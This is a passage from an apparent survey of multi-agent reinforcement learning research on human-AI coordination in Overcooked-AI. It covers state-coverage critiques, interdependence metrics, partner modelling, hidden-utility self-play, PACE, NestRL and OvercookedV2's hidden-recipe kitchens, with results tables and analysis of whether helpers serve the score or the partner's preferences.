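The team trained ten pairs of agents on this game. Each pair succeeded together, but the Bobs failed with Alices from other pairs, whose buttons lit bulbs the Bobs had not learned to interpret. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every Alice.

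To see how much of the gap in Overcooked had the same cause, the team changed the states in which training games began:

1. They took ten agents, let every possible pair play together, and saved every tenth state of the kitchen.
2. They trained each agent in self-play as usual, but started each game from a state picked at random from this collection.
3. They repeated both steps for ten rounds, keeping the total amount of training the same as for ordinary agents.

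Two different agents never learned together, so they had no chance to settle on a shared convention. They only practised from the situations that mixed pairs get into. These were the average scores:

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Ordinary cross-play | Gap | Augmented self-play | Augmented cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
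| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

The first two layouts had hardly any gap to begin with. On the other three, some ordinary pairs failed completely, but none did with the new starting states. *OvercookedV2* concludes that poor coverage of states causes most of the gap, and that the original game is therefore unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. It then introduces kitchens in which only one player can see the recipe.

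They had also played against the agents released with the 2019 game. In Cramped Room, if the human left plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner, or picked up an onion and put it down repeatedly. The agents still had everything they needed to make soup, so they seemed lost rather than committed to a convention that clashed with the human's.

The critique is right about a large part of the problem, but the table supports it more strongly on some layouts than on others. The new starting states removed 87 per cent of the gap in Forced Coordination, 58 per cent in Counter Circuit and 40 per cent in Coordination Ring. In the last two, agents still lost about a quarter of their self-play score when they changed partners.

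The remaining 71-point gap between self-play and cross-play in Coordination Ring is large partly because the extra states also improved self-play. About half the agents scored as they had before, but some found faster routines worth around 300 points. The cross-play score of 198 is close to the old self-play score of 214. Still, agents seem to have lost the faster routines when their partner changed, which could well be a problem of conventions.

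The saved states came from games among the same ten agents that the team later tested together, so each agent had practised from the kind of position that its test partners produce. Nobody could collect such states for a partner the agents had never played with. The experiment is therefore a good way to diagnose the gap among these agents, but it doesn't show how to prepare an agent for a new human.

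The experiment also included no people, and results from Cramped Room suggest that this matters. Separately trained agents lost only 2 points there when they swapped partners. But in the 2019 study, people scored less in that room with self-play agents than with the clone-trained agent, and a few plates on the counters were enough to disrupt the released agents' play. Ten networks trained by the same method are probably much more similar to each other than to a person. Unfamiliar states may still be why agents do worse with people, but cross-play among similar networks won't reveal that problem.

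The 2019 planner remains a problem for the state-coverage explanation. It could plan from any state, but it failed because it was wrong about how its partner would move. The *OvercookedV2* experiments used only agents that learn, so they do not address this evidence.

Carroll and colleagues had proposed another way to widen an agent's experience, by training one agent on many layouts. That might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating, and self-play might then be enough. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark based on this idea. A program generates new kitchens during training, and agents are then tested with unfamiliar partners in kitchens designed by people. Of the methods tried, only one combination generalised even partly, and it used a generator that learns which kitchens to produce.

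They criticise an earlier study by Jha and colleagues, who also trained agents across many kitchens, for using variations of the test layouts. So varied layouts may help, but it is much less clear what works when both the kitchen and the partner are unfamiliar.

Which side is right makes little difference to the question of assistance, because neither problem is solved by finding out what the human wants. Better coverage of states would fix an agent that freezes when it sees a plate on the wrong counter, and a better model of the partner would fix one that keeps going clockwise regardless of its partner. Both agents are already given the soup to make.

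### A good score without much teamwork

The studies in this dispute have so far used the team's score to measure coordination. But in most layouts one player can make soup alone, so a team can score well while its members largely ignore each other. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) proposed counting how often the players depend on each other's actions.

Every action can be described by the facts that must be true before it and the facts it makes true or false. For example, placing an onion on a counter makes it true that the counter holds an onion, which must be true before a player can pick the onion up from there. Two actions form an interdependence when one player's action brings about a fact that the other player's later action requires.

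An interdependence is "constructive" if it meets two further conditions. First, the object must end up contributing to the goal, as an onion does when it goes into a soup. Second, the giver must not get the object back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. Without the second condition, two cooks who pass an onion back and forth would appear to be working together well.

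Biswas and colleagues tested agents from four methods known as COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. All four first produce a varied population of partners and then train an agent to play with them. The researchers used Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, and Forced Coordination, where neither player can finish a soup alone. They recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot. The averages with human partners were:

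| Agent | Layout | Score | Constructive interdependences | Human offers not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | Counter Circuit | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% |
| MEP | Counter Circuit | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% |
| HSP | Counter Circuit | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% |
| FCP | Counter Circuit | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% |
| COLE | Forced Coordination | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| MEP | Forced Coordination | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | Forced Coordination | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
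| FCP | Forced Coordination | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

Score and interdependence were strongly correlated in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). The researchers conclude that the score reliably indicates cooperation only where the task requires it.

The first correlation follows almost automatically from the layout. In Forced Coordination, one player has the onions and dishes, and the other has the pots and the serving area. Every soup therefore takes at least four handovers, three for the onions and one for the dish. A soup earns 20 points, or five per handover if the players make only those four. The averages in the table are all very close to five, so counting handovers in this layout is practically the same as counting soups.

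On Counter Circuit, teams with COLE delivered nearly four soups on average with fewer than two useful handovers, so the players must have been doing most of the work separately. In self-play on the same layout, pairs of COLE agents and pairs of HSP agents both scored 120, but COLE pairs averaged 10.2 constructive interdependences and HSP pairs 1.8, a difference that the score doesn't show.

The last column of the table needs more caution because the method counts putting an onion on a counter as an offer, since the partner could pick it up. It would count this as an offer even if the person only wanted to free their hands.

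A test with a scripted partner avoids this problem. The script always put onions on the middle counter for the other player to cook, following the passing strategy that Carroll and colleagues had described for this layout. HSP and FCP never took up an offer, and their teams scored nothing. COLE ignored 89 per cent of the offers and MEP ignored 76 per cent. All four agents had trained with varied partners, but they failed to join in a simple plan. This could be because they couldn't recognise the plan or because onions on the counter were unfamiliar to them, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

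Handovers are also not always worthwhile. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues gave FCP, MEP and HSP agents an additional reward for constructive interdependence during training. The agents cooperated more, and their task score stayed about the same. The researchers see this as a good result because cooperating more didn't lower the score. But it apparently didn't raise the score either, so training on the score alone gave agents little incentive to cooperate.

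### When an agent learns to keep track of its partner

The agents in the 2019 study had no memory, so they could not build up a picture of their partner. A recurrent network has memory in the form of a hidden state, a set of numbers it carries from each timestep to the next. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a network would learn to represent its partner if it trained only on the score.

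Their partners were programs that differed in how fast they could do two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. A slow partner had to wait between actions, for up to nine timesteps in training and ten in the test. The researchers also added an action to the game that let the agent tell its partner which job to do. A good agent should therefore find out what its partner is fast at and assign the work accordingly.

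The recurrent agent scored higher with new partners than both a network without memory and a recurrent agent trained with only one partner. It also tended to give partners the job they were faster at.

Mon-Williams and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the partner's speed from the agent's hidden state. At the start of a game the probes did no better than ones trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent saw more of its partner. The agent's behaviour suggests that it used this information, which a probe alone cannot show. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a partner halfway through a game with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production fell, then recovered as the agent moved the new partner to the other job.

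The researchers also trained an agent that met the same variety of partners but could not tell them what to do. The probes recovered much less about the partner's speed from this agent's memory, even less than from the memory of the agent trained with one partner. Agents mainly kept track of their partners when the information could change the instructions they gave, and meeting many different partners was not enough on its own.

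As in the two-dish example in the previous section, watching the human is useful only if it can change the assistant's choice. In Overcooked-AI as Carroll and colleagues designed it, players cannot assign each other jobs, so the agent without control is the closer match to the original game. That agent had some use for information about its partner's speed, and it stored relatively little. In a kitchen with one recipe, information about the partner's goal has no use.

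A further experiment by Mon-Williams and colleagues complicates this a little. The researchers trained agents that sensed only the square they stood on, which way they faced and what they held, so the agents never saw their partners. The partners varied in how often they acted at random. These blind agents delivered an average of 9.4 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.1 for a network without memory. The researchers see this as evidence of partner modelling too. The results show that memory and varied partners help, but soup counts are weaker evidence than the probes of what the agents have learned.

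### Why researchers still choose the game

Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) still use the original kitchen in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*. They chose it because both players can see everything, and in such a game, they write, "coordination challenges arise solely from partner behavior". *OvercookedV2* had cited full observability as a weakness, because players who can both see the whole kitchen don't need to tell each other anything.

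Ahmad and colleagues start from a premise that bears on the state-coverage critique, though they do not discuss the critique in their main text. They point out that even when the whole kitchen is visible, a single state doesn't show a partner's timing, hesitation or rhythm of movement, which an agent has to observe over a sequence of actions. If that is right, an agent could have practised from every possible state and still have something to learn about its partner.

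Their agent has a memory and works on two levels. The upper level chooses one of a few "skills", and the lower level carries it out until the upper level picks another. An extra training reward encourages each skill to look much the same across partners and clearly different from the other skills. The aim is for the agent to choose a skill that fits how its partner is playing.

They recruited 25 people to play with this agent and with one from HiPT, an earlier two-level method, and 19 completed both sessions. Teams scored higher with the new agent on all five layouts, averaging 118 against 80 in Cramped Room, 198 against 136 in Asymmetric Advantages, 60 against 46 in Coordination Ring, 62.5 against 40 in Counter Circuit and 35 against 20 in Forced Coordination. These results with real people are useful, but they cannot show how much of the improvement came from modelling the partner and how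 much from seeing more of the kitchen in training.

The training reward is also odd for a study of cooperation. According to the paper's appendix, on every layout except Forced Coordination the agent lost 20 points whenever its partner delivered a soup. This cancelled the 20 points the team earned for the soup, so in training the agent gained points only for soups it delivered itself. At test time the score was shared again. The recipe was the same throughout, so partners could make the game difficult only through their plans and habits.

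## Visible orders and partners with private tastes

In a kitchen with only one recipe, players can't prefer one dish over another. Later versions of Overcooked-AI add tomatoes and award points for several soups, so one cook may want to make tomato soup while the other starts onion soup. Researchers have used these kitchens to train agents to work with partners who have their own preferences. This setup resembles assistance, except that both players can see which soups earn points and the agent still trains on those points.

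### Order lists that both players can read

In the public code, a kitchen's designer writes its orders into the layout file. The blog post *Overcooked* shows a file with six orders, from a soup of one onion to a soup of three tomatoes. Two of the six also appear on a separate list of bonus orders: two onions with a tomato, and two tomatoes with an onion. The file values an onion at 21 and a tomato at 13. If a soup is worth the sum of its ingredients, three tomatoes earn 39 points, and two onions with a tomato earn 55 before any bonus.

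These lists and values apply to the kitchen as a whole and don't include what either player would like to cook. CoGrid, another public version of the game, defines an onion soup and a tomato soup that take the same time to cook and earn the same reward.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, built two kitchens of this kind. Each player's observation includes the orders, along with the layout, the items and the time. So the reward parameter θ is still fixed and public, but it now covers several soups and their prices.

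The extra orders give the players more to disagree about. In the Distant Tomato kitchen, a soup of three onions or three tomatoes is worth 20 points, and a mixture is worth nothing. Tomato soup cooks in 10 timesteps and onion soup in 20, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup still scores better. A second kitchen, Many Orders, has three pots and accepts onion soup, tomato soup, and a soup of one onion and two tomatoes.

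A player who dislikes onions may cook tomato soup in Distant Tomato anyway. That dislike is not part of the shared score, so it belongs to k, the partner's type, in the earlier belief formula.

### Partners who all want onion soup

Yu and colleagues first tried fictitious co-play (FCP), one of the methods in the handover study described earlier. FCP trains a final agent with a varied pool of partners. These partners are copies of several self-play agents, saved at different stages of training so that the pool includes beginners as well as experts.

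In Distant Tomato, the agents in the pool differed in skill and routine, but they all learned to cook only onion soup because they had trained on the same score. The final agent had never needed to handle tomatoes. When a partner put tomatoes in a pot, the agent added onions and ruined the soup.

Yu and colleagues propose Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), which adds partners who play for something other than the game score. It starts from a game with two reward functions. The task reward R_t is the points for soups. The hidden reward R_w describes what the partner likes, and only the partner sees it. The partner's policy π_w maximises R_w, while the other player's policy π_a maximises R_t.

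A solution to this game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can increase its own reward by changing only its own policy. Unlike the assistant in an assistance game, the helper here has a separate reward, which does not fall if the partner's preferences go unmet.

The method turns this game into a pool of partners and then trains an agent with them:

1. The researchers choose a set of events, such as taking a tomato from the dispenser, putting an onion in a pot or delivering a soup. The hidden reward is a weighted sum of these events, R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = w · φ(s, a₁, a₂), where φ records which events happen at a timestep and w assigns points to each.
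2. A program draws the weights at random from short lists. In Distant Tomato, taking a tomato can be worth 0, 10 or 20 points to the partner, and putting an onion in a pot can be worth −10, 0 or 10. The ordinary points for soups may count or not. The lists allow 34,992 combinations, of which the team used 36.
3. For each draw, two networks train together. One learns to maximise R_w and the other R_t.
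4. Many of the resulting partners behave alike, so the program keeps only 18. It calculates how often each event happens on average when a partner plays. Starting from one partner picked at random, it repeatedly adds the one whose event counts differ most from those of the partners it has already kept.
5. The team adds 18 partners that play for the game score. These are early, middle and late copies of six agents trained by maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), a relative of FCP that rewards variety within the pool. The pool now has 36 partners.
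6. The final agent, a recurrent network, trains with partners drawn at random from the pool.

With the reward written out, the final agent's objective is

π_A = argmax_π E[ J(π, π_w(R_w) | R_t) ],

where J is the expected total reward and the expectation runs over the hidden rewards. R_w affects how the partner plays, but R_t alone determines the agent's reward.

The filtering and the score-seeking half of the pool both seem to matter. Yu and colleagues tested the agents in Counter Circuit with the human proxies from 2019. HSP averaged about 107 points in either starting position. It averaged 94 and 100 without the score-seeking MEP partners, and 80 and 89 without filtering, when the team kept all 36 partners with hidden rewards.

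### Why any behaviour fits some hidden reward

Yu and colleagues prove a lemma that for any policy that chooses actions from the current state, there is a hidden reward R_w under which the policy is the partner's half of a Nash equilibrium. They conclude that hidden rewards can represent any human strategy that is consistent and does not adapt to the other player.

The lemma is true, but a trivial reward is enough to satisfy it. Let R_w be zero for every state and action. Then all policies earn the partner the same total, so the partner cannot do better by changing policy. If the other player plays a best response under R_t, the two policies form an equilibrium. The same zero reward fits a partner who cooks only tomato soup, one who cooks only onion soup, and one who walks in circles until the game ends.

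The proof in the appendix rules out this constant reward for most policies, but only because it uses a different objective, in which players also earn a bonus for randomness in their actions. With that bonus, a constant reward fits only a player who chooses every action equally often. The proof still allows any value for the reward of the partner's most likely action in each state, so many different rewards fit the same policy.

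So the lemma does not show that an observer can infer people's wants from their actions. The muddled cook who heads for the wrong ingredient raised the same difficulty. Yu and colleagues' method does not depend on that inference, because it uses hidden rewards to produce varied partners, and the final agent never has to estimate a person's R_w. The pool of partners has to cover the ways people might play, but the rewards behind that play need not resemble people's actual reasons for it.

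### Fourteen soups instead of one

Yu and colleagues tested the agents with scripted partners that had strong and simple habits. One script always tries to put tomatoes in pots. Another spends half its time doing that and half trying to deliver soup. Neither was in the HSP training pool. The comparison agents came from FCP, MEP and TrajDiv, a third method that encourages variety among the partners. These were the average scores:

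| Kitchen | Scripted partner | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato | places tomatoes | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato | places tomatoes and delivers | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
| Many Orders | places tomatoes | 282.6 | 225.8 | 259.2 | 317.8 |
| Many Orders | places tomatoes and delivers | 329.1 | 328.1 | 295.7 | 324.5 |

In the top row, the HSP agent and its partner delivered about 14 soups per game, and the other teams delivered about one. The tomato-placing script never serves anything, so the helper has to keep onions out of the soup, then collect and deliver it. The gap narrows when the partner also delivers.

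In Many Orders, the differences are much smaller, and HSP is level with FCP and MEP when paired with the delivering partner. One likely reason is that the kitchen accepts a soup of two tomatoes and an onion, so an agent that adds an onion to its partner's tomatoes may still earn points.

In Distant Tomato, extra training rewards also encouraged the agents to finish a tomato soup that a partner had started, and discouraged them from starting one. The final agent received 10 extra points for fetching a tomato when a pot had only tomatoes in it and still had room, provided that the partner was not already holding one. It received 5 for adding a tomato if the best possible soup could still be made afterward, and lost 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. The team gradually reduced its extra rewards to zero in the other kitchens, but never reduced them below half in Distant Tomato.

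According to the appendix, the comparison agents also trained with extra rewards, so the rewards alone do not explain the gap. But those agents trained with partners that cooked onion soup, so they would rarely have encountered a half-finished tomato soup. HSP supplied the partners that made the extra rewards useful. The experiment does not show how well HSP would do in this kitchen without those rewards.

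### Sixty volunteers

The study with people had 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens, and more than nine in ten had never played Overcooked. The team slowed the agents to roughly human speed by making them wait seven timesteps before every move. Volunteers in an earlier trial had felt they could contribute little when the agent was much faster.

Each volunteer first played freely with all four agents for as long as they liked and ranked them by how assistive they were. They then played 24 games with instructions to score as highly as possible. Yu and colleagues treat the volunteers' judgement as the more fundamental measure, because a helper can serve a person's tastes well without raising the score.

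The volunteers clearly preferred HSP in four of the five kitchens and ranked MEP higher in the fifth, Coordination Ring. Each comparison within a kitchen is based on only 12 people, but the preference is fairly consistent across kitchens.

In the scored Distant Tomato games, the HSP agent correctly added a tomato to a pot already partly filled with tomatoes 1.41 times per game, and the other three agents never did. Those three added an onion or otherwise spoiled such a pot about 0.4 times per game, compared with 0.21 for HSP. The volunteers generally agreed that HSP was the best partner in this kitchen.

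Yet HSP teams scored lower there than FCP teams, averaging 332 and 306 points in the two starting positions, compared with 351 and 321. Scores varied so much between games that these differences may be due to chance. Still, the volunteers' favourite partner had no advantage in points, probably because most people told to score highly cook onion soup, which every agent could make.

HSP scored higher in Many Orders, averaging 383 against 317 to 324 for the other agents. The paper attributes this to the middle pot, from which the HSP agent collected 5.64 soups per game and the others about two or fewer. This is an improvement in coordination, but it has little to do with any partner's preference for particular soups.

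Volunteers in Counter Circuit also passed onions across the counter more successfully with HSP than with the other agents. Paired with a script that kept leaving onions on the middle counter, HSP scored about 148. This conflicts with the similar test by Biswas, Palod and colleagues described earlier, in which their HSP agent took no onions from the counter and its team scored nothing. Differences in the agent or the script could explain the conflict, but the two papers do not show whether they do.

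### Whose reward the helper maximises

A hypothetical case shows why HSP is not a method for giving people the dish they want, although the Distant Tomato results make it look like one.

A helper has time to make either 10 onion soups or 6 tomato soups. Each soup earns 20 game points. The partner values each tomato soup at 20 and gets nothing from onion soup.

| What the helper makes | Game score (R_t) | Partner's utility (R_w) |
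|---|---|---|
| 10 onion soups | 200 | 0 |
| 6 tomato soups | 120 | 120 |

An agent that maximises R_t makes onion soup even if it knows for certain that the partner wants tomato, because that knowledge does not change the points for either soup. Better inference about the partner's tastes therefore would not make it act like the assistant in an assistance game, which would receive the partner's utility as its own reward and so make tomato soup given the same knowledge.

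The HSP agent helps with tomato soup in Distant Tomato because the two players share the pots. A partner who keeps putting tomatoes in them can spoil onion soup, and every spoiled soup loses the team points. In the invented case, if a partner whose taste the helper ignores ruins a fraction q of the onion soups, the helper expects 200 × (1 − q) points from making onion soup. This is less than the 120 points for tomato soup when q is greater than 0.4.

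An agent trained on the score would therefore switch to tomato soup for a partner who ruins half the onion soups, but keep making onion soup for one who ruins a third. It would make no tomato soup for a partner who dislikes onions just as much but doesn't interfere, because it responds only to the effect of a partner's taste on the team's score.

One can defend R_t as the right target. The paper calls its humans "biased", and some departures from the game score are mistakes the person would be glad to have corrected. A helper that makes onion soup may best serve someone who wants a high score but fetches tomatoes out of habit. In the study's scored games, the instructions made R_t the volunteers' goal.

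But this defence does not fit the example that motivates the method. Yu and colleagues describe a person who dislikes onions, and argue that an assistive AI should follow that person's preference for tomatoes even though tomato soup is a worse way to score. A helper trained on R_t will follow the preference only to the extent that doing so raises the score. Maximising the score helps the person if their taste is an error but disregards them if it is part of what they want, and R_t contains no information about which is the case.

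HSP could become a form of assistance training with one change. The program has the R_w behind each of the 18 partners with hidden rewards, so it could use that R_w to reward the final agent without including it in the agent's observations. The agent would then need to discover its partner's taste to earn reward reliably.

The change would raise two problems that don't matter for HSP. First, different weights often produce the same behaviour (which is why the pool needs filtering), so the agent could not always tell which reward to serve. Second, some of the randomly drawn partners earn 10 points for a "catastrophic placement", an ingredient that makes a promising pot worthless, so an assistant that adopted their reward would help ruin the soup.

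### A partner who serves only one recipe

In Distant Tomato, a partner's taste affects the score by hindering play. For *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, which presents their PACE method, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a kitchen where the partner controls the serving area and will deliver only one recipe.

The kitchen has six ingredients and nine recipes. A counter splits it into a left and a right side, and neither player can cross. The agent makes the dishes on the left, and the partner delivers them on the right. A wall also divides each side into an upper and a lower room. Players see only objects in the room they are in, upper or lower, so the agent has to move to watch everything its partner does.

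Each partner is a program with a favourite recipe, and it touches only the ingredients and dishes that recipe uses. Partners also differ in which of two equally short routes they take and in how often they act at random. Ma and colleagues made 18 partners for training and 9 for testing. The agent plays five games in a row with each partner and keeps a record of its own observations and actions across all five.

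Ordinary reinforcement learning gets stuck in this setup. If the agent makes a dish that the partner does not like, the partner ignores it, and the agent learns very little. It could learn more by looking around the lower room, but the trip earns no points. Agents trained on the score alone soon stop going there, so they never discover that the trip could help them choose a dish later.

PACE pays the agent for finding out about its partner. During training, the program knows which of the 18 partners is playing. A part of the network, the identifier, estimates the probability of each partner from the agent's record of play. The agent's reward at each timestep is

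r + c · P(true partner | record of play),

where r is the game reward and c sets the size of the bonus. An action that helps the identifier recognise the partner therefore earns more. The researchers reduce c to zero over the course of training, and there is no bonus at test time, when the partner is not one of the 18.

The identifier's target is the whole partner, including its habits. Two partners who like the same salad but make random moves at different rates count as different targets, even though the agent should prepare the same dish for both. The bonus can therefore reward some learning that doesn't help the agent choose a recipe. As the bonus shrinks, the game reward dominates, and only useful learning is still rewarded.

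PACE succeeded in 55.3 per cent of test games, while five comparison methods succeeded in between 5 and 11 per cent. An agent that always made the same recipe, out of nine equally likely ones, would succeed in 11 per cent on average. PACE's success rate fell to 17.3 per cent without the bonus, and to 14.3 per cent without both the bonus and the identifier. The full agent visited the lower room about once in each series of five games.

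The remaining gap is large, since agents designed separately for each test partner succeeded every time. The test partners chose from the same nine recipes as the training partners, so PACE had to recognise which familiar recipe a new partner liked. Ma and colleagues argue that their scripted partners are more human-like than agents trained in self-play, but they did not test PACE with people, which they list as a limitation.

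Players share a reward of 10 points for any delivered dish that matches one of the nine recipes. They also earn 1 point when a recipe advances and 0.5 points the first time a player handles an object. The partner's favourite dish earns no extra points, but it matters because the partner leaves every other dish on the counter.

In the terms of the invented case, q is 1, because the partner's refusal makes all other dishes worthless. A helper that cared only about points and one that cared only about the partner's taste would aim for the same dish, and both would have to find out which dish that was. This makes the kitchen a fair test of inferring a preference from behaviour, and a harder one than Distant Tomato, but it cannot show whether a helper cares about points or the partner's taste. A second serving area on the agent's side could show this, because the agent could then deliver whichever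 dish was quickest.

In another experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the partner after the fifth of ten games without telling the agent. PACE still succeeded in 43.5 per cent of games, but it used its reward to detect the change, then cleared its record and started exploring again. An assistance game would hide that reward from the assistant.

### Partners that adapt in return

PACE's partners never change their recipe preference, however many dishes they leave on the counter, whereas people often do, especially if every recipe earns the same reward. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for partners who are trying to adapt to them at the same time. Its lead author also led the study described in the previous section that counted handovers.

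Their kitchens are similar to PACE's. Each recipe needs one ingredient from the left side and one from the right. The players chop both and put them on a shared plate, and the player on the right delivers the dish. The simpler kitchen has three recipes, and every partner can make all of them. The larger one has six, and each partner can make only two.

When Biswas and colleagues trained pairs of networks together in such a kitchen, the partners always succeeded with each other, but in only 18.75 per cent of games with unfamiliar partners. NestRL avoids simultaneous learning by training in levels:

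- Level 0 consists of scripted cooks, each of which makes one recipe whatever its partner does.
- Level 1 agents train with these cooks, so they learn to work out which recipe the other player is making and join in.
- The level 2 agent trains with a group of level 1 agents, whose networks no longer change. It has to allow for the fact that its own actions influence what they do.

A level 1 agent can still change its behaviour during play, because its memory carries over from one game to the next. Only its learning has stopped. In the test, each agent played with ten level 1 partners it had not met in training. The researchers also trained PACE and four other kinds of network in both ways, first with the fixed level 0 cooks and then with adaptive level 1 partners. These were the success rates in the kitchen with three recipes:

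| Network | Trained with fixed cooks | Trained with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL's own | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

All six averages rose, and the paper reports that the rise was significant across partners for all but PACE and LILI. NestRL's own network did not perform best, so training with adaptive partners seems to matter more than the design of the network.

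In the larger kitchen, NestRL succeeded in 77 per cent of games and the other networks in 28 to 41 per cent. But the other networks had trained only with fixed cooks in that kitchen, so the difference may come from the training, the network or both.

Biswas and colleagues also looked at how the agents reached agreement. Level 1 agents learned to wait, and in the three-recipe kitchen they committed to a recipe after the scripted cook in 85.5 per cent of games. The level 2 agent learned to commit before its partner, which it did in 79.6 per cent of games. In those games, the partner's first ingredient belonged to the agent's recipe 84 per cent of the time.

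This is a sensible solution if only the shared score matters. Someone has to choose a dish, but all three earn the same score, so it does not matter who chooses. A person who wanted a particular salad, however, would have to go along with the agent's choice. In an assistance game, the assistant should usually let the human's first moves guide it instead.

In the larger kitchen, the agent could not simply lead, because its partner might be unable to follow. It learned to pick up an ingredient and hold it while the partner reacted. The partner took a median of 12 timesteps to fetch an ingredient it could use when the agent's ingredient suited one of the partner's recipes, and 29 when it did not. In 61 per cent of games where the agent's first choice was unsuitable, it switched to an ingredient the partner could use. Only 21 per cent of the games with a switch succeeded, but none succeeded without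 one.

This is active inference about another player, and the agent would need something like it to discover a person's wishes. Here, though, the agent has to infer what the partner can make. When all recipes earn the same reward, the partner's capability belongs to k, as taste does.

A large language model had the same trouble in the larger kitchen. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol a written description of the kitchen and a set of high-level commands such as "chop" and "deliver". Without any training for the game, it succeeded in 89 per cent of games with adaptive partners in the three-recipe kitchen, where partners could follow its lead. In the larger kitchen, it succeeded in 33 per cent of games overall. Its success rate there rose from 16 per cent in the first game with a partner to 46 per cent in the fifth, so it did learn about its partners, but slowly.

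25 people recruited online played ten games with NestRL and ten with PACE in the three-recipe kitchen. They delivered a dish in 79.6 per cent of games with NestRL and 52.0 per cent with PACE (p = 0.024). On a seven-point scale, they rated NestRL's adaptiveness at 4.42 and PACE's at 2.56. They also rated NestRL as more proactive, but that difference was not significant. PACE had done much better with adaptive programs when it trained with them, so its training partners may also explain some of its disadvantage with people.

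The participants' pay also depended on deliveries. They earned a bonus for each round in which all five dishes were delivered, and any of the three salads counted. Nobody received a secret order. The agent was trained with the same reward as PACE, which gave 10 points for a dish that matched any recipe and small rewards for progress. Biswas and colleagues suggest future work on hidden goals, where the human has private information about the preferred outcome.

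## Recipes that only one player can see

In NestRL's three-recipe kitchen, the players could settle on any salad because every recipe earned the same points. In *OvercookedV2*, only a dish that matches an order earns points, and only one player can see the order. The other player has to find out what to cook.

### How the kitchen hides its order

A recipe is a combination of three ingredients with repeats allowed, so onions and broccoli alone give four recipes. The designer lists each layout's possible recipes. The game draws one at random, with equal probability, at the start of an episode and can draw again after each successful delivery. The team used this redrawing in all its experiments with hidden recipes.

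A block called the recipe indicator shows the current recipe to nearby players. In the experiments, players could see two cells around them and started each episode in random positions. If both players could walk up to the indicator, both would soon know the recipe, so the layouts let only one of them see it. The agents also needed memory, at least to retain the recipe after walking away from the indicator.

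Both players gain 20 points for a correct dish, and in these experiments they lost 20 for a wrong one. During training, agents also received small bonuses for useful steps, such as putting an ingredient in a pot, but only if the step fitted the current recipe. So the recipe affected both players' training reward, although only one of them could see it.

The penalty is meant to discourage a cook who can reach the ingredients, plates, pot and serving area from ignoring its partner and making the two possible soups in turn. According to the team, the penalty reduces the expected score of this strategy to zero.

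By the rules as the paper describes them, a cook who ignores its partner should still finish above zero, because the game draws a new recipe only after a correct delivery. If the cook's first soup is wrong, the order stays the same and the next soup is right. Half the orders therefore take one soup and earn 20 points, and the other half take two soups and earn nothing overall. The average order earns 10 points and takes one and a half soups, which is 6.7 points per soup, compared with 20 for a cook who knows the order.

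### How the other cook can find out

The team designed three classes of layout, which differ in how the uninformed cook could learn the recipe. Each class has a simple and a more complex version.

In Grounded Coordination, one player sees the recipe indicator and the other has to prepare the dishes. The informed player can try to signal the recipe without losing points, by leaving an ingredient on a counter or moving in a particular way where the cook can see it, but this works only if both players know the code. Alternatively, pressing a button displays the recipe for a while but deducts points. The display is "grounded", meaning that the cook can rely on it without knowing anything about the partner's intentions.

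The button's value depends on what the cook already believes. If the cook assigns probability p to the order being onion soup, an onion soup earns 20p − 20(1 − p) = 40p − 20 points on average. This is 0 when p is 0.5, 16 when it is 0.9 and 20 when the cook is certain. For a single soup, the team should give up as many as 20 points to press the button if p is 0.5, but no more than 4 if the cook is already 90 per cent sure.

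Test-Time Protocol Formation has no such button, but the game shows the players when a delivery succeeds. This feedback comes too late to help with that order, because the game draws the next recipe straight away, but the cook can use it to learn what the partner's signals mean. If the partner put an onion on the left-hand counter before a successful onion soup, the cook can try onion soup the next time an onion appears there. A failed delivery is also useful when there are only two recipes, since the order must be for the other one. Two strangers could build up a code this way during a game.

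The cook learns about the partner's type, k, from successful deliveries. Once the cook knows k, it can work out θ from the partner's next signal.

Demo Cook has no button or success signal, so the cook has to watch which ingredient the informed player puts in the pot. Adding the ingredient both reveals the recipe and helps make the soup. An informed player who put in broccoli to signal "onions" would spoil the dish, so the cook can interpret the choice correctly by assuming only that its partner wants the points.

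### Scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners

*OvercookedV2* tested four training methods, with ten separately trained agents for each. Two were ordinary self-play and the state-augmented self-play that the team had used to diagnose the original game. A third was fictitious co-play (FCP), with a pool of eight self-play agents, each saved at three stages of training.

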